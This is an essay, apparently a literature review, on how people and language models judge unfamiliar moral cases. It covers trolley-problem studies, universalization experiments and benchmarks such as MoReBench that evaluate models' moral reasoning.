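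Churchland thinks people in moral arguments usually try to bring about this change. In the abortion dispute, both sides cite rules, one about the right to life and the other about a woman's right to control her own body. But he thinks they spend most of their effort on whether an early embryo is more like a cluster of cells or a defenceless person, with each side pointing to the similarities that favour its own answer.

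Prototypes would also help explain what Jackson, Pettit and Smith found puzzling. A brain that has learned from examples does respond to a pattern in the facts. But the pattern may exist only in the strengths of millions of connections between brain cells, and the person may be unable to state it.

But Martin also judges by likeness to examples. His prototype of a private message has paper and an envelope, while Ruth's has someone writing to a reader they have chosen. Churchland's account explains why they see the phone differently, but not why Ruth's view is better. To explain that, one has to say that the writer's choice of reader matters and the paper doesn't. A particularist can say this about the phone without claiming it holds in every case.

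### What the examiner can conclude

When Ruth leaves the phone alone because the messages were not meant for her, she may have applied a principle about privacy, seen directly which fact mattered, or matched the phone to a prototype, and her answer would be the same each time. A review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two people who raise the same difficulty. Gerry is predictable because he accepts a set of moral principles, and Patty because she reliably assesses the reasons in each case. An examiner who sees only their verdicts and stated reasons may be unable to tell which is which.

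Someone can therefore show that she understands a new case without showing that she applied a principle to it. This holds even on Hills's demanding account of understanding, since "the messages are for my flatmate" is a reason even if Ruth has no view about messages in general. An examiner who insisted on hearing a principle would fail Patty and might well pass Martin, who has been reciting his principle for years.

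Holism does suggest a useful kind of test case, in which a familiar feature stops counting in the usual way. An examiner could describe several acts that are better because somebody enjoys them, and then ask about the two boys and their cats. A learner who has memorised "pleasure counts in favour" will say that the boy who enjoys what he does acts slightly better. A learner who avoids this mistake may have seen the difference for herself, or she may have a principle with an exception for malice. The result therefore won't settle the dispute between Dancy and the generalists.

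The dispute affects what an examiner should ask when someone judges two similar cases differently. Suppose Ruth won't read her flatmate's messages but reads a postcard addressed to her flatmate. A strict generalist would want a principle that separates the two cases. A particularist might be satisfied with a relevant difference, for instance that people who send postcards know that anyone may read them. Dancy mentions a more lenient view, on which it is enough that a relevant difference exists, even if Ruth doesn't know what it is. An examiner can't be that lenient, because Martin could also claim that there is some unknown difference between letters and phones.

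## How do people handle moral cases they have not met before?

The good judges discussed in the dispute over particularism are mostly imaginary, but psychologists have put unfamiliar moral cases to thousands of real people. Many of these people judge the cases consistently but cannot say what they are responding to. An examiner who wants the right verdict for the right reason may therefore get only the right verdict.

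Many of the cases are versions of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the version called Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Most people accept diverting the boxcar but not pushing the man, although both acts kill one person and save five.

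### Moral grammar

John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, explains such verdicts by comparing them with grammar. People can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to say why, and Noam Chomsky concluded from this that speakers rely on rules they can't state. John Rawls suggested in 1971 that our sense of justice might work in a similar way, and Mikhail developed this into a theory. He argues that people can quickly judge an endless variety of unfamiliar cases, and that they largely agree. They can't have memorised a verdict for every case, so he concludes that they work the verdicts out from principles, which they must hold tacitly because most people can't state them.

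People have to work out who does what to whom, and why, before they can apply a principle about harm to a story. Mikhail thinks they do this unconsciously. The story of Push contains nothing about means or side effects, but the listener realises that the bystander needs the man's body to stop the boxcar. In Switch, the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty, so the death is a side effect. The listener can then apply the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect of pursuing it.

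In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Marc Hauser, Fiery Cushman and colleagues reported a large set of verdicts on trolley dilemmas, collected over the internet. They found that the verdicts fitted the doctrine of double effect and varied little with gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion. Hauser later left Harvard after the university found him responsible for scientific misconduct, and in 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that he had fabricated and falsified data in research on monkeys. Those findings did not concern the trolley studies, but they are a good reason to look for confirmation from researchers who worked without him.

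Mikhail is surely right that people don't store a verdict for each case, but it is less clear that they use specifically moral principles instead. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between acting and failing to act, and between means and side effects, also affect people's nonmoral representations of events. They argue that these representations then shape moral verdicts. If so, people who judge Push more harshly than Switch may be relying on a general way of understanding actions, and we don't need a separate moral grammar to explain the pattern.

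McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, doubt that moral judgement needs underlying principles. They compare it to packing a suitcase. Frequent travellers quickly see which things belong in the case because they have sorted things this way so often. Similarly, a child who keeps hearing that hitting is wrong and that kicking is wrong may group them together as "causing harm to people". With practice the sorting becomes automatic, and the child can look as if they are following a rule. Like Churchland's prototypes, this would let people judge new cases by their similarity to old ones, although McHugh and colleagues think that what counts as similar changes with the context and the person's goals.

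The theory still has to explain which similarities people respond to. Few people have practiced distinguishing harm used as a means from harm caused as a side effect, and adults don't generally scold children for one while excusing the other. Yet people seem to respond to this difference in stories about boxcars, speedboats and sharks.

### Verdicts that people can't explain

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, compared people's moral judgments with the principles they could state. They tested three principles: harm caused by acting is worse than harm caused by failing to act, harm caused as a means to a goal is worse than harm caused as a side effect, and harm caused through physical contact with the victim is worse than harm caused without it.

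Six minimal pairs, which are pairs of cases that differ in one feature, test each principle. For example, Frank pushes a man off a footbridge to stop a boxcar, while Evan pulls a lever that drops the man off it. Both use the man as a means, but only Frank touches him. Jeff differs from Evan in failing to act, because he doesn't pull a lever that would keep the man from falling. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it there. Unlike Evan, Dennis doesn't need the boxcar to hit the man.

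The 332 participants were volunteers on a website, and a quarter of them had studied moral philosophy. They rated each act on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Their average ratings differed significantly in the direction the principle predicted on 17 of the 18 pairs, and differed in the same direction, but not significantly, on the remaining pair. Most of the differences were small. Across the six pairs for each principle, the average difference was about 0.9 points for the principle that distinguishes acting from failing to act, and about half a point for each of the other two. These averages don't show how many individuals followed a given principle.

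Cushman and colleagues then showed participants pairs of cases that they had judged in line with a principle and asked them to justify the difference in their judgments. The table gives the percentage of the 526 usable answers that fit each description. An answer could fit more than one.

| What participants did | Acting or failing to act | Means or side effect | Contact or no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
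| Gave an adequate reason | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Gave a reason that didn't fit their own verdicts | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Said they were unsure how to justify them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied that there was a moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Blamed a slip or added facts to the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

Almost everyone who gave an adequate reason named the principle that the pair of cases was testing. So most people could state the principle about acting, but fewer than a third of the answers gave an adequate reason for distinguishing means from side effects, even though the participants had just drawn that distinction. Hills would say that people who cannot explain the distinction lack part of what understanding requires, while Sliwa could credit them with understanding if the distinction is sound. The 81 per cent figure for the principle about acting is harder to interpret, because people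 may have worked out the principle only when asked. As Cushman and colleagues acknowledge, the method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at proving that it took place.

Many participants could see that physical contact with the victim had affected their verdicts, but some then rejected it as a reason. One wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive". This person had applied a principle to a new case and then rejected the principle. An examiner who believed that contact matters would have marked the verdict as a success. So even consistent verdicts on new cases may come from a surface feature that affects nearly everyone, including the examiner.

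These results differ from an earlier finding that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt called moral dumbfounding. People insist that it is wrong for a brother and sister to have sex, even in a story where no harm results, but can't say why. McHugh and colleagues suggest that people rarely discuss taboos and so get little practice at giving reasons for them. Cushman and colleagues point out that the verdict on the siblings may need no deeper principle than "incest is wrong", which people can state. It could be a memorised answer. The verdicts on Evan and Dennis are harder to explain as memorised answers, because hardly anyone has learned a rule about levers and footbridges.

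### Learning a rule from a few examples

Researchers disagree about how people could come to follow principles that nobody has stated to them. Mikhail thinks that children hear too little about such distinctions to learn them all from experience, so some of the principles must be innate. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues in *Rational Rules* (2021) that children can infer many of the principles from a few examples by ordinary statistical reasoning.

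Part of his argument relies on the size principle, under which examples that all fit two rules are stronger evidence for the rule that covers fewer kinds of case. If the correct rule covers h kinds of case, and each example is equally likely to come from any of them, the probability of a particular series of n examples is (1/h)^n.

For instance, suppose a girl's parents tell her off for reading a letter, then a diary, then a note passed in class. A narrow rule about private writing on paper might cover four kinds of thing: letters, diaries, notes and school reports. A wider rule might cover those and four more: emails, text messages, conversations with a chatbot and search histories. The probability of her three examples is (1/4)^3, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule and (1/8)^3, or 1 in 512, under the wider one. The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 8 to 1, up from 2 to 1 after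 the first example. Each further example on paper would double this ratio again.

Her earlier beliefs also count. If she first thought the wide rule was four times as likely as the narrow one, she should now think the narrow rule is twice as likely as the wide one. If her parents then scold her for reading a text message, she should abandon the narrow rule, because the example has zero probability under that rule.

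Martin comes out better in this calculation than in the phone test. His three examples were all letters. A rule that covers only letters gives them a probability of 1, which makes them 512 times as probable under that rule as under the wide one. His mistake in the kitchen may have been a sensible conclusion from a poor set of examples. But that depends on how his teacher chose them. If she taught him before anyone had a phone, she couldn't have used one as an example, so its absence is no evidence that the rule excludes phones. A learner who knows this should return to what he thought of the two rules before the lesson.

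Nichols uses the same reasoning to explain why people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. Adults correct children for hitting, grabbing and breaking things, and much less often for failing to stop someone else from doing so. If the rule also forbade letting harm happen, it would be surprising for nearly all the examples to involve doing harm. A child can therefore infer a rule against doing harm, although no adult has ever mentioned the distinction. Nichols and his colleagues have also taught adults made-up rules by example. People tended to conclude that a rule covered only actions when every violation they saw was an action, and they inferred a wider rule when some violations involved leaving things as they were.

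The size principle describes how someone can work out how far a rule extends without understanding its point. The girl with the diary might correctly conclude that she shouldn't read school reports because they fit the pattern of her examples, yet have no idea what harm reading one does. She also has to think of candidate rules, such as "private writing on paper", because the principle doesn't supply them. A child who had thought only of "things in drawers" would draw a different conclusion from some of the same scoldings.

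### What if everyone felt free to do it?

In some new cases, people have neither a rule nor examples of one, and they seem to make one up on the spot. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, studied "threshold problems", in which an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. Many people think it is wrong to skip an election, even though one missing vote will almost certainly not change the result, and they explain why by asking, "What if everybody did that?"

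Levine and colleagues suggest that when people ask "What if everyone did that?", they mean to ask what would happen if everyone felt *free* to do it. Taken literally, the question would make it wrong to be a dentist, since society would collapse if everyone became one. But most of us already feel free to become dentists, and few of us want to. So the answer should depend on how many people would do something if they thought they were allowed to.

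To test this, they invented a story about a lake where twenty holidaymakers fish. Someone brings out a new hook that catches far more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. A man called John wants to use it. In one version, nobody else is interested. In the other, everyone else would like to use the hook but has decided against it out of worry for the fish. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use the hook and that no rule forbids it, so the fish are safe.

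Of about 600 participants, 76 per cent thought it was acceptable for John to use the hook if nobody else wanted to, but only 44 per cent thought so if everyone did. In a further experiment with 250 people, everyone in the story wanted to use the hook but was personally committed to traditional fishing. John's using one was acceptable to 51 per cent of participants when too many hooks would destroy the fish, and to 93 per cent when the lake could support any number. The other fishermen disapproved equally in both versions, so the participants can't simply have been copying their disapproval.

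Levine and colleagues also express the idea as a formula for the probability that someone will find the act acceptable:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here n is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, U(n) is everyone's total welfare if all n of them acted, and U(0) is total welfare if nobody did. The number τ measures how much the difference in welfare affects the verdict, and β is a general leaning for or against. If τ is 1 and β is 0, an act that would make no difference to total welfare if everyone felt free to do it has a probability of one half. If it would reduce total welfare by two units, the probability falls to about 12 per cent.

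To pass Hare's test, John must be able to accept the same permission for everyone, even in other people's positions. The participants came close to this in one respect, because they considered more than what John stood to lose. In another version, he runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if the fishermen all used it too. Although he would profit whatever they did, only 42 per cent of participants accepted his using it when the fishermen also wanted it, compared with 71 per cent when they didn't.

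In the first experiment, people picked convincing explanations from a list, and 77 per cent of responses to threshold problems endorsed "What if everybody did that?" These people may simply have recognised a stock phrase and a familiar wrong, overfishing. Familiarity is a less convincing explanation for the results of a later experiment, in which each participant judged John's choice six times, with a different number of interested fishermen each time. The harm began above four users for some participants and above ten for others. Among participants whose verdicts changed, acceptance fell mainly where the number of interested fishermen passed the danger point in their own version. They could not have known where that point was from a memorised dislike of overfishing.

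But only 27 per cent of the participants changed their verdicts. Of the rest, 55 per cent of the participants always said that John could use the hook, and 18 per cent always said that he couldn't. Both these groups may have judged by what John's hook would actually do, or by whether a rule forbade it. Levine and colleagues also excluded 39 per cent of the recruits from the first fishing experiment, and half of those from the repeated one, for failing questions that checked whether they had followed the story. The findings therefore show that some people universalise in some new cases, which is all that Levine and colleagues claim.

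They also tested 185 children aged 4 to 11 in a Boston park, using two stories in which Jimmy wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. In one story the other children don't want a stone, and in the other they do but have decided to leave the path intact. In response to the first story they heard, children were more likely to say that taking a stone was okay when only Jimmy wanted one, and the researchers found no sign that this changed with age. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had thought that such reasoning appeared only in adults, usually after training in philosophy. But he judged people by the justifications they gave, and a five-year-old may respond to what would happen to the path if everyone took a stone long before she can explain why it matters. The effect was small, though, and nearly four in five of the children who heard both stories gave the same answer to both.

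It is still unclear how people imagine a world in which everyone feels free to act in a given way. If people stopped respecting queues, for example, each of them would have to anticipate what the others would do, knowing that the others were doing the same. *How do People Universalize?* compares people's verdicts on queue-jumping with several models of how they might simplify this task. Levine and colleagues point out that people also have to decide what to universalise. If John uses the hook on 17 July, nobody thinks that the rule is "everyone called John may use it". People seem to pick out the relevant description effortlessly, and the formula can be applied only after they have done so.

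### Psychopathy and rote knowledge

Psychologists have long suspected that people with psychopathy, a disorder marked by callousness and a lack of remorse, know right from wrong only by rote. If so, they should, like Martin, answer familiar questions correctly without understanding the reasons behind the answers.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested how people handle new moral cases, using a distinction that most young children can draw. They say that hitting another child is wrong even if the teacher allows it, but that talking in class is fine if the teacher doesn't mind. Psychologists call the rule against hitting moral and the rule against talking conventional. The question about the teacher's permission is a small test of a new case. A child who has only memorised "no hitting" and "no talking" has no instruction for it, but one who knows that hitting hurts somebody can work out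 that permission doesn't make it right.

Blair gave stories of this kind to ten men with psychopathy and ten without, all inmates of secure British hospitals. He expected the men with psychopathy to treat hitting as a mere breach of the rules, like talking in class. Instead, they treated talking like hitting, saying it would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. They were also less likely than the other men to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. Blair suggested that they were trying to show how well they had learned the rules because they wanted to be released. A man who wanted to look good but had no feeling for the difference would have reason to condemn both acts.

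But a man who knows the difference has the same reason, so Blair's result can't distinguish between the two. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove that reason in a 2012 study of 109 imprisoned offenders. They told the offenders that half of the listed acts were moral violations and asked which ones, so anyone who called every act a moral violation would get only half of them right. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but some components of the score did, as did intelligence. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that people with psychopathy can't know what is morally wrong.

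This removes the main support for the claim that they fail the test, but it doesn't show that they understand. An offender can sort the acts correctly if he knows how other people classify them, and a clever man with no concern for victims could have learned that as he learned the highway code. The acts were also familiar. The men's explanations in Blair's study may be better evidence of what they lacked, though they come from only ten men. In 2018, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld pooled the research on psychopathy and moral judgement and found only small associations between the two.

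The answers that count as correct are also open to doubt. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that communities often treat arbitrary conventions as moral matters, which is a problem for theories on which conventional rules can't be moral. Someone who insists that wearing the wrong clothes to a funeral is wrong, whatever the family says, may have learned the rule in a community that treats it as moral.

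### Order effects among philosophers

If ordinary people judge new cases by features they would not endorse, training might help. Philosophers have offered this reply to experiments on the general public, and *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments (guest post)*, on Daily Nous, calls it the expertise defence. The argument is that moral philosophers spend years comparing cases, stating principles and looking for inconsistencies, so their verdicts should be steadier than other people's.

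Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged Switch and either Push or a version called Drop, in which a lever drops the victim into the boxcar's path. The scale ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

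On average, participants rated Push 5.3, Drop 4.5 and Switch 3.7. These results, obtained without Hauser's involvement, confirm that people judge using someone as a means more harshly than harming someone as a side effect, and more harshly still when it involves a push. But the rating of Switch depended heavily on the order of the cases. Participants who saw Switch first rated it 3.2, while those who had already judged Push or Drop rated it 4.2. The rating of Push hardly changed. As a result, 24 per cent of participants rated Push and Switch as equally bad when they saw Switch first, and 45 per cent did so when they saw it second.

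The philosophers' verdicts shifted as much as those of the other academics. Half of the participants were told to consider how they would respond to variants of the case and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. It made no difference whether philosophers said that they already knew the trolley problem, were experts on it or had a settled opinion about it. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases alike when Switch came first, and 56 per cent did when it came second. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, although the difference could be due to chance.

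It is less clear whether the order also changes the principles that philosophers accept. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* that, in the 2012 study, 62 per cent of the philosophers who had seen Switch first later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who had seen Push first. He suggested that some of them reached their verdicts in other ways and then chose a principle to fit. The second study did not reproduce this result. In that study, 62 per cent of the philosophers who had seen Push or Drop first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 59 per cent of the others.

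The second study did find a similar effect among the other academics. Of those who had judged Push, 60 per cent endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 50 per cent of those who had judged Drop. The victim is a means in both cases, so the doctrine treats the two cases alike. The physical push seems to have made some people feel there was a large difference to explain, and the doctrine was the available explanation. If an examiner had asked these people for their reason, they would have given a respectable one, but it would not have been what produced their verdict.

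Many of the participants who condemned Push and then Switch would have accepted Switch if they had met it first, so their principle depended on the order of the cases. They may well have thought they were doing what the test of new cases asks for, by concluding from Push that it was wrong to kill one person to save five and then applying that principle to Switch. An examiner who gave everyone Push first would not notice the effect of order, because people who rated the two cases alike would look consistent. To detect it, the examiner would have to give other people the same cases in the opposite order.

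## How do language models do on new moral cases?

Mikhail could argue that people work out their verdicts on Push and Switch, since they can't have memorised them. That argument fails for a language model, which has probably read both cases, dozens of variants and the papers on why people accept one and condemn the other. Like people, GPT-4 and Claude 2 judged harm used as a means more harshly than harm caused as a side effect, even in newly generated stories. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature review from the philosopher Seth Lazar's research group, mentions this as a sign of competence. But the models may have learned the distinction from texts about the doctrine of double effect.

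Language models often give impressive moral advice. In UAB Reporter, Joshua May cites studies in which many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the New York Times's Ethicist column, but he worries that "you can perform well but not understand". Researchers have since tested models on less familiar cases. Some check whether a model finds the morally relevant features, while others look at its verdicts, its reasons, its actions, or whether its judgements are consistent with one another.

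### A familiar answer that is wrong

In *Nature* in February 2026, Haas, May and colleagues distinguished moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its answers are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it gives those answers because of the morally relevant considerations. Kant's shopkeepers perform equally well because both deal honestly, but only one acts out of duty. Models also raise the facsimile problem, since they may only be reproducing moral reasoning from their training data.

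Haas and colleagues recommend questions that models have not seen before and that expose a model that is guessing what the examiner wants to hear. Their example, as reported in UAB Reporter, involves artificial insemination and "a father becoming his own half-brother". The case arises when a man donates sperm so that his son and daughter-in-law can have a child. Genetically the child is the donor's son, so the man who brings him up is also his half-brother. The usual objections to incest don't apply, because nobody has sex with a relative and the donor and the mother are not related by blood. There may be other objections, for instance that the son felt unable to refuse. But a model that has learned to condemn incest may condemn this case just because it sounds like incest.

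*Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Moore and Gottlieb that discusses the facsimile problem, offers a similar case in two versions. A man is infertile, and his father agrees to help. In one version, the father insists on having intercourse with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with full disclosure and everyone's consent. A model that condemns both as incest has missed the difference. But the versions differ in both intercourse and secrecy, so they aren't a minimal pair. To find out which of these a model responds to, an examiner would also have to ask about a secret donation and about intercourse that all three had agreed to.

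Models can also make the opposite mistake and fail to object when they should. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) describes a question about an infertile couple who want a sperm donation from the wife's brother. If they use the wife's own egg, the child's genetic parents will be brother and sister. One of the best-performing models in that evaluation missed this problem and encouraged the couple. The request resembles ordinary cases of a relative helping with fertility treatment, which a model may have learned to support. One bad answer from one model doesn't show much about models in general, but testing a model on both this case and the father's is useful because it can't get both right by always objecting to donors from the family or by never objecting.

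### Published and unpublished cases

Most research has used much tidier cases. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain that existing tests mainly measure whether models match human judgements on carefully prepared stories. *Discerning What Matters*, the 2025 study that criticised the use of pre-selected features, seems to have made the first direct comparison of models and people on both published and unpublished cases.

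Its first experiment used twelve stories from published datasets. In one, a doctor in a war zone has enough medicine for either a child or an elderly patient. Six language models and 22 members of the public answered the same five questions about the stories: which features mattered morally, how much each mattered, why it mattered, what the person should do, and what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs, without knowing who had written them, and chose the better one on each of the five points.

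The researchers turned these choices into a score, β, for each model. The members of the public have a score of zero, and the probability that a grader prefers the model's answer to theirs is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

A β of 0 means that graders choose the model's answer half the time, and a β of 0.4 means they choose it about 60 per cent of the time.

The second experiment used twelve everyday stories from an unpublished collection. The researchers removed morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. They also asked professional philosophers to answer the questions, and a new group of 586 people graded the answers. The table shows how often graders would prefer each model's list of relevant features to the public's, with β in brackets.

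| Model | Published stories | Unpublished stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% (0.33) | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% (0.24) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% (0.17) | 47% (−0.14) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% (0.14) | 41% (−0.35) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% (−0.21) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five points, and GPT-4o did better on four. On the unpublished ones, three models were worse at picking out what mattered, and Claude and Gemini were also worse at judging how much it mattered. No model was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Such a model could explain why the flatmate's messages are private once it had picked them out, but it might focus too much on the kettle.

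The experiments can't establish whether the models had memorised the published stories, because the second set of stories was newer, noisier and more neutrally worded, and any of these changes could have caused the drop. The people in the comparison also changed, and the new group may have written better answers. The researchers chose the best human answer to each story but used each model's first answer, which favours the people.

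The graders' ratings are also hard to interpret, because they didn't rate the philosophers' answers significantly higher than the public's on any point. Philosophical training may not help with everyday stories, or the graders may have been unable to recognise a better analysis. According to the study, differences in style between people and models may also have influenced them. Even the largest drop was modest, since graders would still prefer Claude's list of features in two comparisons out of five. Newer systems have also replaced all six models, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

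### A thousand cases with distractions

Lazar also worked on a much larger study with a more optimistic conclusion. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 short cases. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, then did the same for versions with distractions. Some versions added irrelevant details to the story. Others began with a short happy, sad or neutral narrative, or with an unrelated chatbot conversation.

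The researchers compared the lists without human markers. A separate program converted each feature into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers measured how close the features from the two versions were. A score of 1 means that the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. Because even unrelated moral cases have something in common, the researchers also compared answers to randomly paired cases, which scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. A model's answers to the clean and distracting versions of the same case scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed but seemed to have little effect on their content.

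The measure can detect failure, since a much smaller and older model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, sometimes scored no better with distractions than the other models did on unrelated cases. Lazar concludes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the stronger models "see right through the noise", and that moral sensitivity in written cases seems basically solved. He adds that the test may not be discriminating enough.

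The test measures whether a model's answers stay the same, not whether they are right. As Kilov and colleagues point out, a model that gave the same generic answer to everything would get a perfect score for stability. They rely on earlier research to show that models do well on clean cases. An average can also hide an important omission. If nine of a model's ten features match at 0.86 and the tenth has no match above 0.61, the average is still about 0.84, even if the tenth feature should have decided the case.

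The cases were also easier in one respect than the unpublished stories of 2025. GPT-5.4 wrote the new cases, and the researchers preferred those that scored highest on a dictionary of words associated with particular moral concerns, whereas the 2025 study had removed morally loaded words. A model that relies on words such as "betrayed" could therefore do much better in the later study without having become any better at noticing what matters. More probably, the newer models are better and the test was also easier, but the two studies can't show how much each contributed.

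Any written case makes the task easier, because its author has already decided what to mention. Lazar thinks that someone who has boiled a real situation down to fewer than 500 words has done almost all the work of moral sensitivity. Video leaves more of that work to the model. On EgoNormia, a 2025 test that used frames from first-person videos, models did far worse than people. Lazar objects that its multiple-choice format requires a right answer even though many of the clips are ambiguous. He and his colleagues have annotated 190 clips of their own, but they have no human results for comparison, and he draws no firm conclusion.

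### Same features, different verdict

A model can list the same features twice and still reach different verdicts. The short narratives in the 1,000-case study came from research by Shaw and colleagues, who found that an irrelevant emotional story could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. This is consistent with the later finding that the lists stay much the same. Similarly, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers would presumably have mentioned one death and five rescues whenever they judged Switch, but they judged it more harshly after seeing Push.

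*Discerning What Matters* reports that researchers in 2022 could reverse models' moral verdicts by rewording a story without changing its moral content. UAB Reporter quotes Haas and colleagues on models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief reply in the model's own words. The format might also influence a person, but someone who understood why an act was wrong would be unlikely to call it right because the question was multiple-choice.

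MINT Lab describes a study that tested 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. The models had strong preferences, for example choosing truth over loyalty 93 per cent of the time. But when a dilemma was rephrased, even the most advanced models made the same choice in only 60 to 80 per cent of cases. An examiner who used only one wording might therefore think a model was more firmly committed to truth than it was.

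In another experiment, models had to decide when someone may break a rule, such as when a customer wants to jump a queue. Their answers depended heavily on the literal rule and on particular words, with a correlation of 0.90 for some keywords. Those models date from 2022 or earlier, but the result shows how a model could get many verdicts right by responding to words that usually go with the right answer. It could fail when the words suggest a different answer from the one the reason supports, as in the case of the donor and his son.

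Language models also respond oddly to familiar dilemmas, such as those in the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* studies these dilemmas because models often apply moral judgements inconsistently when values conflict in concrete situations. MINT Lab reports that GPT-4 had nearly absolute preferences where people's were moderate. On a scale where 1 means that a feature always decides who lives, GPT-4 scored above 0.9 and people scored about 0.6. This may be because the model had learned what most people prefer and turned it into a rule.

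A comparison of two questionnaires shows the gap between principles and cases more directly. One asks how far respondents endorse general values such as fairness and loyalty, and the other asks them to judge short stories about breaches of those values. People's answers to the first explained between 17 and 38 per cent of the variation in their answers to the second. For GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the figure was between 1 and 10 per cent, although each model was reasonably consistent within each questionnaire. The values the models stated hardly predicted their judgements. Martin has a similar problem when he endorses privacy but reads the messages, and people's stated values don't predict their judgements very well either.

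Most of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better than these figures. But the 1,000-case study doesn't show that the problem is gone, because it didn't collect verdicts from the models.

### What does a score of 70 per cent mean?

A model's reasons may be better evidence of understanding than its verdicts, but they are harder to mark. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked philosophers to write a marking scheme for each of 1,000 dilemmas, with over 23,000 criteria in total. A criterion might be that the answer identifies the people affected. A model writes an analysis of the dilemma, and an automatic judge decides whether it meets each criterion, giving more weight to the more important ones. The dilemmas don't need an agreed verdict, because the marks depend on the considerations and the reasoning.

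The best models scored between about 60 and 75 per cent. MINT Lab reports that on average they met 77.5 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harm but only 41.5 per cent of those for logical reasoning. The lab takes this to mean that models have learned to sound inoffensive without learning the reasoning that should support their answers.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) reply in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that nobody knows how well a person would score. The philosophers wrote marking schemes rather than analyses, so a score of 70 per cent could be better or worse than a person's. To make the tasks comparable, Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write marking schemes too. Claude Opus 4.6's schemes covered 89 per cent of the philosophers' points and GPT-5.4's covered 88 per cent, although the same models' analyses had scored about 70 per cent.

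Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. Under *MoReBench*'s instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include and shouldn't depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and proposed a more general version of any that broke this rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. In total, 44 per cent of the criteria were rewritten, and the average score for the tested models' original analyses rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

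GPT-5.4 and Gemini rewrote a test that they had also taken, but their scores rose about as much as the other models' did, so there is no obvious sign that they favoured themselves. A more serious worry is that the rewriting may have removed what made the test demanding. For example, a criterion for Ruth's dilemma could require an answer to point out that the chatbot might encourage Clara to skip meals, and to explain how that affects what Ruth may read. A more general version might require only that the answer consider Clara's safety. This version is fairer to someone who argues from Clara's privacy, but a stock answer about teenagers would also meet it.

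The results for small models make this worry harder to dismiss. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models tested, scored 89.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.9. LLaMA 3.2 3B's analyses met only 54 per cent of the original criteria on a sample of 100 dilemmas, but its marking schemes covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar conclude that small models have a good deal of moral knowledge but need help organising it. A sceptic would say that it is easy to list considerations that apply to nearly every dilemma, such as autonomy, honesty and the people affected. To choose between these explanations, it would help to know how many of the philosophers' points about one dilemma appear in a model's marking scheme for an unrelated one.

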